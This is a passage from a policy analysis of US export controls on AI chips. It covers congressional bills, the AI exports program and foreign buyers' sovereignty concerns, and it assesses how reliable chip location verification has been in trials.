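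The capacity view can work as an incentive only if governments know what they would gain by improving their laws. The law firms' summaries explain how Commerce can add a country to the list of five, but none describes how a country can get off it. Malaysia could pass its data centre law in 2027, build a register and start winning cases, and its companies would still need a licence for every shipment. These changes could help only in the review of each application.

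## Withholding exports or selling widely

Audits, limits built into chips and tests of a partner's laws all depend on a supplier being able to attach terms to a sale and enforce them later. Some analysts and members of Congress do not believe suppliers can do this with certain buyers, especially Chinese companies, and would sell them no advanced chips. Many officials and chipmakers worry more about lost sales, because they expect customers who cannot get American equipment to buy Chinese equipment and stay with it.

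### The case for selling nothing to some buyers

In January 2026, BIS set conditions for H200 sales to China, such as customer screening by the buyer. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, concluded from these conditions that no policy on AI chips for China can be permissive, enforceable and safe for the United States all at once. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that he would therefore ban all such sales.

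After chips are delivered to China, American officials have little power to search a data centre in Shenzhen, and a Chinese court is unlikely to punish a company for breaking an American licence. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS found that the buyers' promises would be hard to verify because chips can change hands there. The most likely buyers also have documented ties to the Chinese military, and the US Defense Department lists one of them, Tencent, as a Chinese military company.

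The January rule caps each chip's shipments to China at half its American sales, so the cap rises with American sales. Khawam puts the ceiling at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Reaching it would have given China three times the new supply its own factories could provide that year. BIS's November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply a data centre in Malaysia that rents about 760 chips of that power to Chinese companies. The January ceiling is more than a thousand times that number, and inspectors have much less access in China than in Malaysia.

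According to Combs, McGuire also objects that American companies are short of computing power. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that supports tighter controls, argues that American firms should not have to queue behind customers in hostile countries. A chipmaker that can sell everything it makes loses little by refusing a Chinese order. This argument will weaken when supply catches up, but the one about enforcement would still hold.

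Some AI developers also favor withholding these chips from China. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has compared selling them there with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips, and Nvidia profits from selling them, so both companies have a commercial interest in whether exports are allowed.

### The AI Overwatch Act

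Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, as the administration was preparing to license H200s for China. His committee approved it 42 to 2 in January. In April, Republican Jim Banks, Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four other senators introduced their own version, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Both draw on the law on major arms sales, which has required the government to notify Congress in advance since 1976.

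Suppose Alibaba orders H200s and BIS wants to approve the sale. Under the two versions, the process would be roughly this:

1. BIS sends the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees the application and the proposed licence, with the quantity, the buyer and the conditions.
2. Under the Senate version, BIS also certifies that the sale will not reduce the supply of chips to Americans or erode the US lead in computing power. It must certify as well that it has enforceable ways to ensure that Alibaba does not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking, even indirectly.
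3. BIS waits at least 30 days, or 60 in the summer, when Congress is usually in recess.
4. Under the House version, Congress can use the wait to pass a joint resolution blocking the licence. The president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.
5. If Congress does not block the sale, BIS may issue the licence.

The vote in the fourth step would rarely stop a determined president. According to Khawam, members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales, and none has blocked a sale. Congress has more influence before the formal notice, when the State Department consults the committees privately and usually holds back a sale if a senior member objects. The committees would have as much influence over chip exports only if BIS adopted a similar custom.

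The certification could matter more. Chinese law obliges companies to help the security services, and the Senate bill requires BIS to explain how the licence conditions deal with such laws. It is hard to see how an official could honestly certify that a large Chinese technology company will never support the state's surveillance, even indirectly. If officials took the wording literally, they would block most of the sales that the process was designed to review.

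For stronger chips, BIS would have to refuse. The table applies the Senate bill, as introduced, to orders from Chinese companies.

| Chip | Result |
|---|---|
| H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and on sale before 2026 | Certification and a 30-day wait |
| Data-centre chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more | Refusal |
| Data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,000, first marketed in 2027 | Refusal |
| Gaming GPU that its maker does not design or market for data centres | Outside the bill |

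The third row is a response to Nvidia's H20, which the company designed to fall just below an earlier limit. Oddly, BIS could license an H200 for China but not a newer chip with a third of its processing power. The bill would also end existing licences for Chinese companies and freeze new ones until two weeks after the administration sends Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

The bill's supporters would still let American cloud companies that the government designates as trusted deploy chips in most countries without a licence, as long as the companies kept ownership and control of the chips. Khawam reads this as an attempt to tie allies to American technology, which is also the aim of people who want to sell widely.

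By July 2026 Banks had put a version of the Act into the Senate's annual defence bill. According to his office's summary, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), this version would ban exports of the most advanced chips to hostile countries for 18 months and require certifications for weaker ones. The summary lists no power for Congress to vote down a licence. If the ban began in December 2026, it would last until June 2028.

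As of 5 December 2026, the Act is not law because Congress has not passed the defence package that contains it and the Chip Security Act. Until negotiators publish the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the House's blocking vote has survived. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65 per cent.

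A similar measure, the Gain AI Act, failed a year earlier. It would have let American companies buy advanced chips before Chinese companies could. The Senate passed it, but it was left out of the final defence bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. Nvidia is in a weaker position this time. On 1 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of its chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. A day earlier, the company had signalled openness to limits on sales to hostile countries, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

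### Selling the whole package

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has argued that the United States is better off if Chinese AI runs on American chips. On this view, strict controls let domestic chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon take over the Chinese market, while sales earn revenue and preserve American leverage. Microsoft and Nvidia made a related argument when they lobbied against the Biden administration's rules, warning that allies who could not get American chips would turn to China.

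The administration's main programme for selling to the rest of the world began with Executive Order 14320 of 23 July 2025, which told the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. Commerce asked companies for comments in October, then ran its first call for proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026 under the name American AI Exports Program. The terms are in a notice in the Federal Register (2026). Groups of companies, called consortia, had to offer five layers together:

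- hardware, including chips, servers, storage, networks and cloud services
- data pipelines and labelling systems
- AI models
- security for the models and systems
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

An American company must lead each consortium. Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value comes from the United States. Americans must also own at least 51 per cent of the company behind the model. As an exception, a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the model in a package for its own country, so a Brazilian developer's model could go into a package sold in Brazil but not in Chile. Members, subcontractors and local partners cannot come from China, Russia or the other "countries of concern".

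When the Commerce Department approves, or "designates", a package, American officials include it in a menu they offer to foreign buyers. The consortium may also get faster review of its export licences and referrals for federal loans. In May, the US Export-Import Bank started ExportAI to finance designated exports (Pillsbury, 2026).

Commerce's broad security criteria cover how a package would deal with export controls, end users and end uses, and whether its cybersecurity is consistent with American standards such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Applicants describe their security measures and compliance programme. The notice sets no minimum score, and no single factor decides the result. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime*, this gives officials wide latitude.

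More importantly for diversion, a consortium in this first round did not have to name a buyer. Commerce could therefore assess the sellers and their plans, but not the customer who would run the system. Designation does not guarantee an export licence, so BIS still has to examine the buyer when a sale requires one. A local company in Malaysia that chose a package containing advanced chips would still need BIS's permission to receive them, though the application might move faster.

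Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November Commerce designated 33 packages, or 42 per cent of that number, under the new name American SI Exports Program. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counts 19 lead companies, several of which lead more than one consortium. In one package, Salesforce offers its own cloud system, data tools and AI agents, which can run on its own or other companies' models, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

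The programme's first designations came nearly 16 months after the order. Commerce had intended to decide within 60 days of finding an application complete, so the last decisions would have come by about 20 September. A second route opened on 30 November for companies pursuing a particular foreign deal. They need to supply only the layers that the deal requires. Because these applications start from a specific sale, officials could learn more about the buyer.

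Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that Commerce might approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If a Brazilian bank had already chosen Microsoft, for example, designating Microsoft's package would win no customer from a Chinese rival. The notice partly addresses this by favouring proposals for markets where American support could sway a buyer who is also considering technology from a country of concern, but it does not require proposals to target such markets.

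Other sales happen through direct agreements with governments. In November, Commerce agreed to let Qatar receive tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). The State Department also leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI and its supply chains. Combs (2026), in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, reported new initiatives to enlarge it in June. In August, the department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026).

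### What happened to the H200 sales

Licensing H200s to China could have tested Sacks's argument. In April 2025 the administration banned sales of the weaker H20, then reversed itself within months. In December it said it would allow sales of H200s and AMD's comparable MI325X, and it later imposed a 25 per cent tariff on chips bound for China.

Chinese officials called emergency meetings and told large technology companies to pause their orders, then granted some conditional approvals, reportedly requiring the companies to buy Chinese chips as well. In August 2026 Nvidia said its revenue from chips for Chinese data centres was near zero. According to Eastland, Nvidia said on its November earnings call that it had stopped selling licensed H200s, although it had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region over the previous three months. BIS's case-by-case policy remains in place.

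So neither the large sales that McGuire feared nor the American hold on the Chinese market that Sacks hoped for seems to have come about. McGuire thinks Beijing's refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, since Chinese companies badly need computing power. Wei Shaojun, a Chinese industry leader, told state media in January that China imports chips "to catch up better", which is a different reason for caution about Sacks's theory. If he speaks for the government, American sales would help Chinese developers without persuading China to stop building its own chips.

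### How good the alternatives are

Supporters of withholding chips assume that the alternatives are poor and will stay scarce for years. In early 2026 Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative, were well behind Nvidia's in performance and production capacity. Alibaba's leading AI scientist said in January that the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years was at most 20 per cent, mainly because of the shortage of computing power.

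The same shortage limits what Huawei can sell abroad. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the company was offering buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand a few thousand older Ascend chips and remote access to a more advanced system in China, but had not yet closed a deal. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* reported in November 2026 that Huawei and other Chinese companies had expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America. That could include phones and telephone networks, so it is weak evidence that Huawei could replace a refused order for 10,000 GPUs.

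People who favour selling widely assume that Chinese products are already good enough for many customers, or soon will be. Their case is stronger for models than for chips. Anyone can download the best Chinese open-weight models, and a hospital does not need the world's best model to summarise its records. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that more efficient methods let developers such as DeepSeek produce strong models with less computing power, and that using AI across an economy now matters as much as building the best model. But a foreign company can run a Chinese model on American chips, so selling chips alone would not keep customers using American models. This may be why the exports programme calls for all five layers.

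The best evidence would be what buyers do after being refused, but BIS does not publish a list of them. The lasting refusals on record mostly concern China and other embargoed countries. In friendlier countries, the more common problem has been delay or uncertainty, as with the limits the Biden administration planned for most of the world and the licences Malaysian companies now need. These cases show that buyers resent waiting, but not how many gave up and bought from Huawei.

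The strongest argument against banning chip sales to China, which Huang repeated to Congress on 1 December, is that a ban gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. Supporters of a ban can answer that Beijing already protects that market, and that Huawei has plenty of customers because Chinese developers want more chips than domestic factories can make. Huawei's main constraint is manufacturing. Congress is trying to tighten that constraint through the Match Act, a third bill in the defence package, which would press the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China.

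For sales outside China, supporters of withholding can cite the shortage of Chinese chips as a reason not to sell quickly. If Huawei cannot fill a large order for several years, the United States can make a doubtful buyer wait for an audit or a better law. Advocates of selling widely would reply that waiting risks losing the buyer, because a government that builds its public services on a Chinese cloud system will not replace it when the American licence arrives. How long the United States can wait therefore depends on Chinese chip production, which is growing from a low base and is hard for outsiders to measure.

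The Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act would require the administration to give Congress a strategy that includes estimates of Chinese chip production for 2026 and 2027 and an assessment of whether China would cut back its own chip programme if it could buy American chips.

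## The buyer countries' objections

Foreign governments that run hospitals, tax offices or weapons on imported AI do not want another state to be able to watch those systems, cut them off or change the terms of supply. The American debate over withholding chips or selling them widely is mostly about American interests rather than these concerns.

Some buyer countries already depend heavily on American companies. The Straits Times' *Britain's reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026) reports an estimate by Chi Onwurah, who chairs the British parliament's science and technology committee, that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft supply up to 80 per cent of the cloud services the government buys. Hospital trusts are moving patient records to American clouds, and the tax authority has given Amazon a ten-year contract worth £473 million. According to the European Commission's *Cloud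 and AI Development Act* (2026), a draft law, three non-European companies control over 70 per cent of the EU's cloud market.

A buyer of military AI may also depend on a country that is not party to the sale. Addad and colleagues advise suppliers to check early whether a third country's trade rules apply. If a French camera system contains American chips, for example, Washington could have a say in its sale to Brazil.

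### Surveillance through the supplier

Data-residency laws govern where data is stored, but under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American investigators with a warrant can obtain data from an American company wherever the company stores it. A hospital in Lyon could satisfy a residency rule by keeping its records on servers in Marseille, but if Microsoft runs those servers, American investigators can still obtain the records with a warrant.

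French senators questioned Microsoft in June 2025 about US access to French data. Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, conceded under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that the questions concerned data from UGAP, the body that buys services for French schools and town halls.

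A provider can face contradictory orders. The EU's Data Act bars it from handing over non-personal data on a unilateral foreign request, while the CLOUD Act may require it to comply. Propp (2026), in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, reports that the EU and the United States have negotiated over this since 2019 but the talks have stalled under the second Trump administration. The Dutch government recently cited the CLOUD Act when it blocked an American company from buying the operator of the national ID system.

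European practice weakens the complaint somewhat. Propp notes that Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland and Spain can also compel companies to produce evidence held abroad. Moving records from Microsoft to the French company OVH would probably reduce a hospital's exposure to American warrants, but OVH has acknowledged that it complies with the CLOUD Act too.

Export enforcement adds another way for information to leave the country. BIS's November 2026 rule requires chip suppliers to collect information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool also sends readings such as power use to the company's cloud service. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the tool does not by default require customers to share their chips' location with Nvidia or the US government.

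However, an optional control can later become a requirement. Nvidia first offered its tool as optional, but by early November 2026 it had made the tool a condition of official partner status for South-East Asian cloud companies, weeks before the wider requirement for non-US neoclouds. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company is also creating a team for national security and global intelligence, which is unlikely to reassure foreign defence ministries.

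The host government may know less than the supplier about who is importing chips. On 1 December Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that he had asked Washington for a list of companies importing Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysia could have collected this information itself by licensing imports, but its customs officers now need American help to monitor equipment in their own country.

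### Loss of service over someone else's conduct

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on senior officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The officials lost access to Visa, Mastercard, Amazon and Booking.com. Propp says the episode helped convince Europeans that they could no longer confidently rely on American cloud companies.

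The June 2026 directive, which led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, reinforced that fear because European customers had done nothing to cause it. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Anthropic's older models stayed available, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*.

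Onwurah raised a larger fear when she told Bloomberg that "the president could kill parts of critical national infrastructure by turning it off." She calls the CLOUD Act a legal "kill switch", but that law mainly concerns access to data. The power to stop a service comes from sanctions and export controls. This distinction matters for the remedies because encryption can make seized data unreadable but cannot keep a service running.

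Businesses share the worry, though the evidence comes from companies that benefit from it. In a survey by Proton, which sells encrypted e-mail and storage, 74 per cent of respondents were worried about losing access to services, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Some British politicians object to foreign control of a kill switch and want one of their own. Tim Clement-Jones, a member of the House of Lords, has proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres.

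Chips that the buyer owns are harder to cut off than a cloud service. Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, a column in India's Business Standard, warns that remote-control features in chips threaten national sovereignty. Sharma also writes that there is no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting to remotely disabling chips over an export violation. A ministry that owned its GPUs could therefore keep using them after a quarrel with Washington, though it might lose access to repairs and software updates. If 5 per cent of its 1,000 GPUs failed each year and it could buy no replacements, it would still have about 860 after three years. Offline licensing, in which chips stop without fresh permission, would remove this protection unless the buyer's own government could sign the permissions.

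A whole country can also lose supply because of a few companies. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that, in the worst case, the November rule could reduce Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, The Straits Times reports. That case assumes that data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed. The national economy could absorb that, but an operator with loans to repay might not, even if none of its chips had gone missing.

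### Unequal terms

G42 could lose its chip approval in April 2027 if it does not become an American company, a risk its American competitors do not face. It told EnterpriseAM that it already has substantial American ties and will comply with all requirements. If the administration insists on the change, Emirati leaders will have to choose between keeping control of their national champion and securing its chip supply.

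Good security does not seem to have been enough to earn G42 equal treatment. In October 2025, after the UAE had promised to invest in the United States, Washington approved chip exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle. According to Semafor, G42's controls already met industry standards, so it had few improvements left to offer.

Malaysian operators also face licensing requirements that their American competitors do not, but the country's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" when asked about the American rules. Countries that depend on this supply may complain less in public than in private.

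The US government can answer that its courts have more power over American companies than over foreign ones. The European Commission applies similar reasoning to American companies. Its draft Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud providers into four levels for public contracts in sensitive areas. The table uses Propp's account of the levels and the Commission's estimates of how many public contracts each would cover.

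| Level | What the provider must show | Share of contracts | Prospects for an American provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An EU entity hosts the data in the EU, and no foreign law makes the provider report software flaws before anyone exploits them | About 70% | Mostly good through EU subsidiaries, though US reporting laws may conflict |
| 2 | Also, no foreign state can reach the data or stop the service | About 20% | Difficult because of the CLOUD Act and sanctions law |
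| 3 | Also, no foreign state or company controls the provider | Under 10% | Excluded without an exception |
| 4 | Also, no foreign control over components, and the highest EU cybersecurity certification | About 1% | Excluded |

Public bodies could still use a provider that fell short if no reasonable alternative existed. The Commission could also open level 3 to providers from countries that protect personal data adequately, have no power to make the providers interrupt their service, and open their own public cloud contracts to EU companies, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. The United States would struggle with the condition on interruptions, but it could see which laws to change. Malaysia has no comparable guide to getting off BIS's list of diversion-prone countries. BIS could publish one without losing assurance,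 since it could still refuse countries that failed the conditions.

The EU's member states and parliament have not yet agreed on the draft, and most of it would apply a year after it came into force.

### Which remedies a supplier could accept

Buyers can encrypt their data and keep the keys. Microsoft promises this in its European sovereign cloud, along with storage in Europe and European control over access, according to BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle*. If only the buyer has the keys, a provider that receives a warrant can hand over only unreadable files. But a computer normally has to decrypt data to process it, so the provider could read it at that point unless the processing used confidential computing. Providers may also keep access to buyers' systems after installation. Captain Compliance's *BSI Releases C3A Criteria*, on cloud guidelines from Germany's cybersecurity agency,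 describes this access as hard to address through standard contracts or encryption alone.

A supplier can let buyers hold the keys to their data and still check where its chips are. The location check relies on a separate secret key inside each chip. The supplier must not share this key, because a buyer with a copy could use a computer in Kuala Lumpur to respond to checks meant for a chip in Shenzhen. If buyers hold their data keys, the supplier can no longer read their work, which matters if the export terms restrict what the chips may be used for.

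#### Limited reports

A location report needs only the chip's signed identity, a digest of its firmware and the time its reply took. It can leave out power use and working hours, which might let a foreign analyst guess that a defence ministry was training a large model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the method may reveal only a chip's general location. If the chips sign the reports but do not encrypt them, the buyer's officials can read a copy of each one. They should not delay the reports to inspect them, since that would make the chips look farther away.

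A supplier could accept this for a ministry or hospital that uses its own GPUs and has no outside customers. For a company that rents out chips, the same report would contain no information about the customers on whom the November rule depends. The company could give its customer list to its own government, which would send BIS only the relevant names, but BIS would then have to trust that government to include all of them.

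#### Jointly run servers

Several governments could run the verification servers together. Suppose the United States, Malaysia and Japan each keep one in Kuala Lumpur, and a chip passes if at least two servers record a reply within 5 milliseconds. Each government could falsify its own server's timing. If the United States falsely reported a slow reply, the chip would still pass on the other two servers' results, which would also expose Malaysia if it falsely reported a fast reply from a chip in Shenzhen.

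This arrangement gives the United States less assurance than running every server itself, because Malaysia and Japan could agree to lie. Washington could avoid almost all of that loss by insisting that its own server be one of the two that clear a chip. Washington could then still fail an innocent operator's chips, but Malaysia would have a record it could use to contest the result.

The servers also have to stay in place. If someone moved the American server to Shenzhen with a batch of smuggled chips, the chips' replies would arrive quickly and look legitimate. The three servers could detect such a move by regularly timing one another. IAPS estimates that each server would cost about $25,000, or about $75,000 for all three, so money is not the main obstacle. Nvidia would still have some power because it controls the chips' certificates and firmware.

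#### Contracts with notice and appeal

Most AI vendors' standard terms put the risk of a government order on the customer, according to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026). These terms often treat the order as force majeure, an event outside the parties' control, which excuses the vendor from providing the service but usually does not excuse the customer from paying. A German insurer that had committed €300,000 a month to Fable 5 on such terms could have owed about €190,000 for the 19 days it was unavailable.

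Large customers may be able to negotiate proper notice, a duty to restore service quickly, lower fees if they have to use a weaker model, and the right to end the contract without penalty. These clauses don't weaken export enforcement, so a vendor's objection to them would be commercial. But a contract can't require the vendor to break its own country's law. The EU has tried to counter foreign orders with its Data Act and an older blocking statute, but Propp says neither has proved notably effective.

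Real protection against a cut-off would therefore have to come from the supplying government. It could promise notice of policy changes, such as the 90 days that the November rule in effect gave existing data centres, though buyers might use the time to stockpile chips. If it suspected diversion, it could not safely give that notice, because the operator could use the time to ship the servers out. It could instead suspend deliveries at once, then give written reasons and a prompt appeal. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe should seek guarantees of access in return for data centre investment, and back its demands with credible trade threats.

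#### Several suppliers

Using several suppliers protects a buyer from one government's decisions only if the suppliers are under different governments. G42 has developed relationships with AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, but all three are American, like Nvidia. Huawei is outside American control but has few chips to spare, and buying from it would make the buyer dependent on China.

Europe's own alternatives are limited. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wants Europe to develop and run capable models itself. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says that the French developer Mistral has fallen far behind and that Europe has too few large data centres and too little electricity. In cloud services, French courts and the data protection authority accepted in 2023 that only Microsoft could run the national health data hub, though France now plans to move it to a French provider.

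A weaker fallback may be more realistic for many services. A hospital could keep an open-weight model on its own machines to summarise records if its main supplier stopped service. It would need to test the replacement in advance, and it could not count on developers to keep publishing new models. A fallback reduces the supplier's bargaining power but does not affect the supplier's checks on its own chips.

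#### Multilateral verification

An international body could check every participating country, including the supplier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* concludes that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Most other methods need years of research. Inspectors might verify what the chips had been doing by rerunning some of the work in a data centre that every side trusted, which the study calls "a tall order".

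For a ministry worried about surveillance, inspectors and cameras are more intrusive than a timing check, even if the inspectors come from several countries. According to the study, export controls make monitoring easier by reducing the number of governments that have to take part. Countries that want more chips of their own may distrust the scheme for that reason.

A supplier could accept international inspectors in addition to its own checks. If the inspectors replaced those checks, the supplier would have to rely on a body where countries it suspects might have a vote. An agreement limited to inspections would leave Washington free to favour American companies when deciding who may buy the next chips.

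## Can a chip's own report be trusted?

People arguing over who should run the checking servers assume that the chips' replies are true. But an owner who has sold the chips to a buyer in China has a strong reason to fake the replies, and controls the building, the network and the machine. Chip reports are much less useful for export control if such an owner can fake them cheaply.

### Five assumptions behind a report

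A location report combines a chip's signed statement of its identity with the time the chip took to reply. The report is true only if five conditions all hold.

| What must hold | How it could fail | What the checker would see | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's key stays secret | The owner copies the key to a computer near the approved site | A normal, fast reply | Not from the replies |
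| The firmware is genuine | The owner loads an altered version | A digest that does not match the maker's reference file | Yes, unless the attacker also controls the code that reports the digest |
| The checking servers are honest | Someone takes over a server or moves it | A false delay from that server | Probably, if other servers time the same chip |
| The chip is online | The owner unplugs it, or it breaks | Replies that stop | Yes, if somebody tracks which chips should reply |
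| The owner has installed the tool | The owner never enrols the chip | Nothing at all | Only if a register shows that the chip exists |

A copied key is the most dangerous failure because a fake report made with it passes the check. Published research shows that someone who physically possesses a server can defeat some guarantees of confidential computing, the feature these reports rely on. Nvidia acknowledged this limit in an August 2025 white paper, which Tee and Happel cite.

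The effort of extracting keys still protects the check to some extent. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 4,000 chips needs 4,000 keys. If each took a day of laboratory work, ten teams would need 400 days, and the chips would lose value in the meantime. A flaw that exposed every key in one chip model would remove this protection at once.

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their physical quirks, which would leave no key to copy. Their method scored perfectly on 24 chips, but the confidence interval extends down to 98.5 per cent. At that rate, 1,500 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would fail to match. The researchers also say it would probably take several rounds of deliberate attacks to show that nobody can imitate a chip quickly enough to pass.

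The firmware condition is harder to meet than it looks, because most GPUs cannot run the whole exchange themselves. In a later IAPS design document, the server's main processor handles the exchange for them. If that processor could copy the GPU's credentials, an owner could leave the processor in Malaysia and ship the GPU to China. The design therefore lets the processor pass on messages the GPU has signed but not create them.

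Dishonest servers are easier to deal with because honest ones can outvote them. IAPS cites a 2021 study in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmark servers moved a machine's apparent position by about 700 kilometres. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a timing method meant to stay accurate even when a large fraction of the participants cheat. A similar method has already handled an innocent error. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, one of 169 measuring stations recorded a reply in under a millisecond from a GPU that was supposedly far away, because the station's operator had registered the wrong location. The method discarded the reading because it contradicted all the others.

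The last condition is the weak point of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. When the tool was entirely optional, Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to use it. Nvidia now requires cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI to use it. But Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, quoting TechCrunch, reports that the tool gives Nvidia no data directly and cannot identify smuggled stock on its own. A buyer of smuggled servers in Shanghai would not install it. The 100,000 GPUs covered show how widely customers have adopted the tool but, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out, not how well it works against diversion.

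### How accurate the trials have been

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that timing can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 kilometres) and that working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 version rudimentary. Neither gives the number of sites or the error in kilometres. Nvidia has been no more specific about its own software, which is about as accurate as other internet-based location services, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which relies on a Reuters report.

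Nobody seems to have published a full field trial, in which landmarks time signed replies from exported AI chips at many sites while some of the owners try to cheat. The certificate study comes closest. That study used public measuring stations around the world to test whether GPUs rented from cloud providers were where the providers said. IAPS also cites two earlier studies of ordinary network computers, the second of which is *BFT-PoLoc*.

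| Test | What it located | Landmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate study, early run | A rented machine listed in Sofia | 30 | Somewhere in a circle of 3,168 km radius |
| Certificate study | A rented Nvidia B200 | 168 | Within 44 km of its listed data centre |
| Certificate study | A rented Nvidia V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of its listed site |
| European study, 2022 | Network computers | 80 | Median error under 100 km |
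| *BFT-PoLoc*, United States, 2024 | Network computers | 450 | Similar |

Only the B200 result clearly meets the 50-mile claim, and it depended on a station so close that the reply took only 0.79 milliseconds. The V100's error was more than three times the claimed 50 miles, although almost as many stations took part. A median error just under 100 kilometres would also miss 50 miles (about 80 kilometres). A dense network of stations can therefore achieve 50-mile accuracy, but a buyer in a poorly connected region should not expect it.

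The certificate study's test was also easy. The method had to reject 11 false locations, and it rejected nine in the early run and all 11 in both later runs. The locations listed for the early run included Sydney, Tokyo and New York, which are thousands of kilometres from Sofia. Even so, the method could not rule out Reykjavik from timing alone. The listed cities did not test a hard case, such as telling Singapore from Kuala Lumpur, which are 300 kilometres apart.

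The owners of the rented machines were not trying to deceive anyone. For the B200, the stations timed replies from an open port on the server, and those replies carried no signature from the GPU. The study identified the GPU separately, by its pattern of memory delays. These results show that the timing method can locate a server whose owner cooperates, but not whether it would catch an owner who lies about the server's location.

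Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes plans for a government-funded institute to attack the company's verification product. Lucid would not see the test plan in advance, and the results would be published even if they were bad. To pass, the product would have to detect unauthorized movement of GPUs, among other things. Because Lucid sells the product, the institute's independence will matter a good deal.

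Location checks for chips have been simulated more extensively than they have been tested in trials. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged location methods on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only timing checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. They then modelled more than 10 million scenarios. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did, but that timing still has "serious limitations". Simulations can cover a wide range of costs and smuggling rates, but they cannot establish the error rate of a system that nobody has yet run at scale.

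### What silence can reveal

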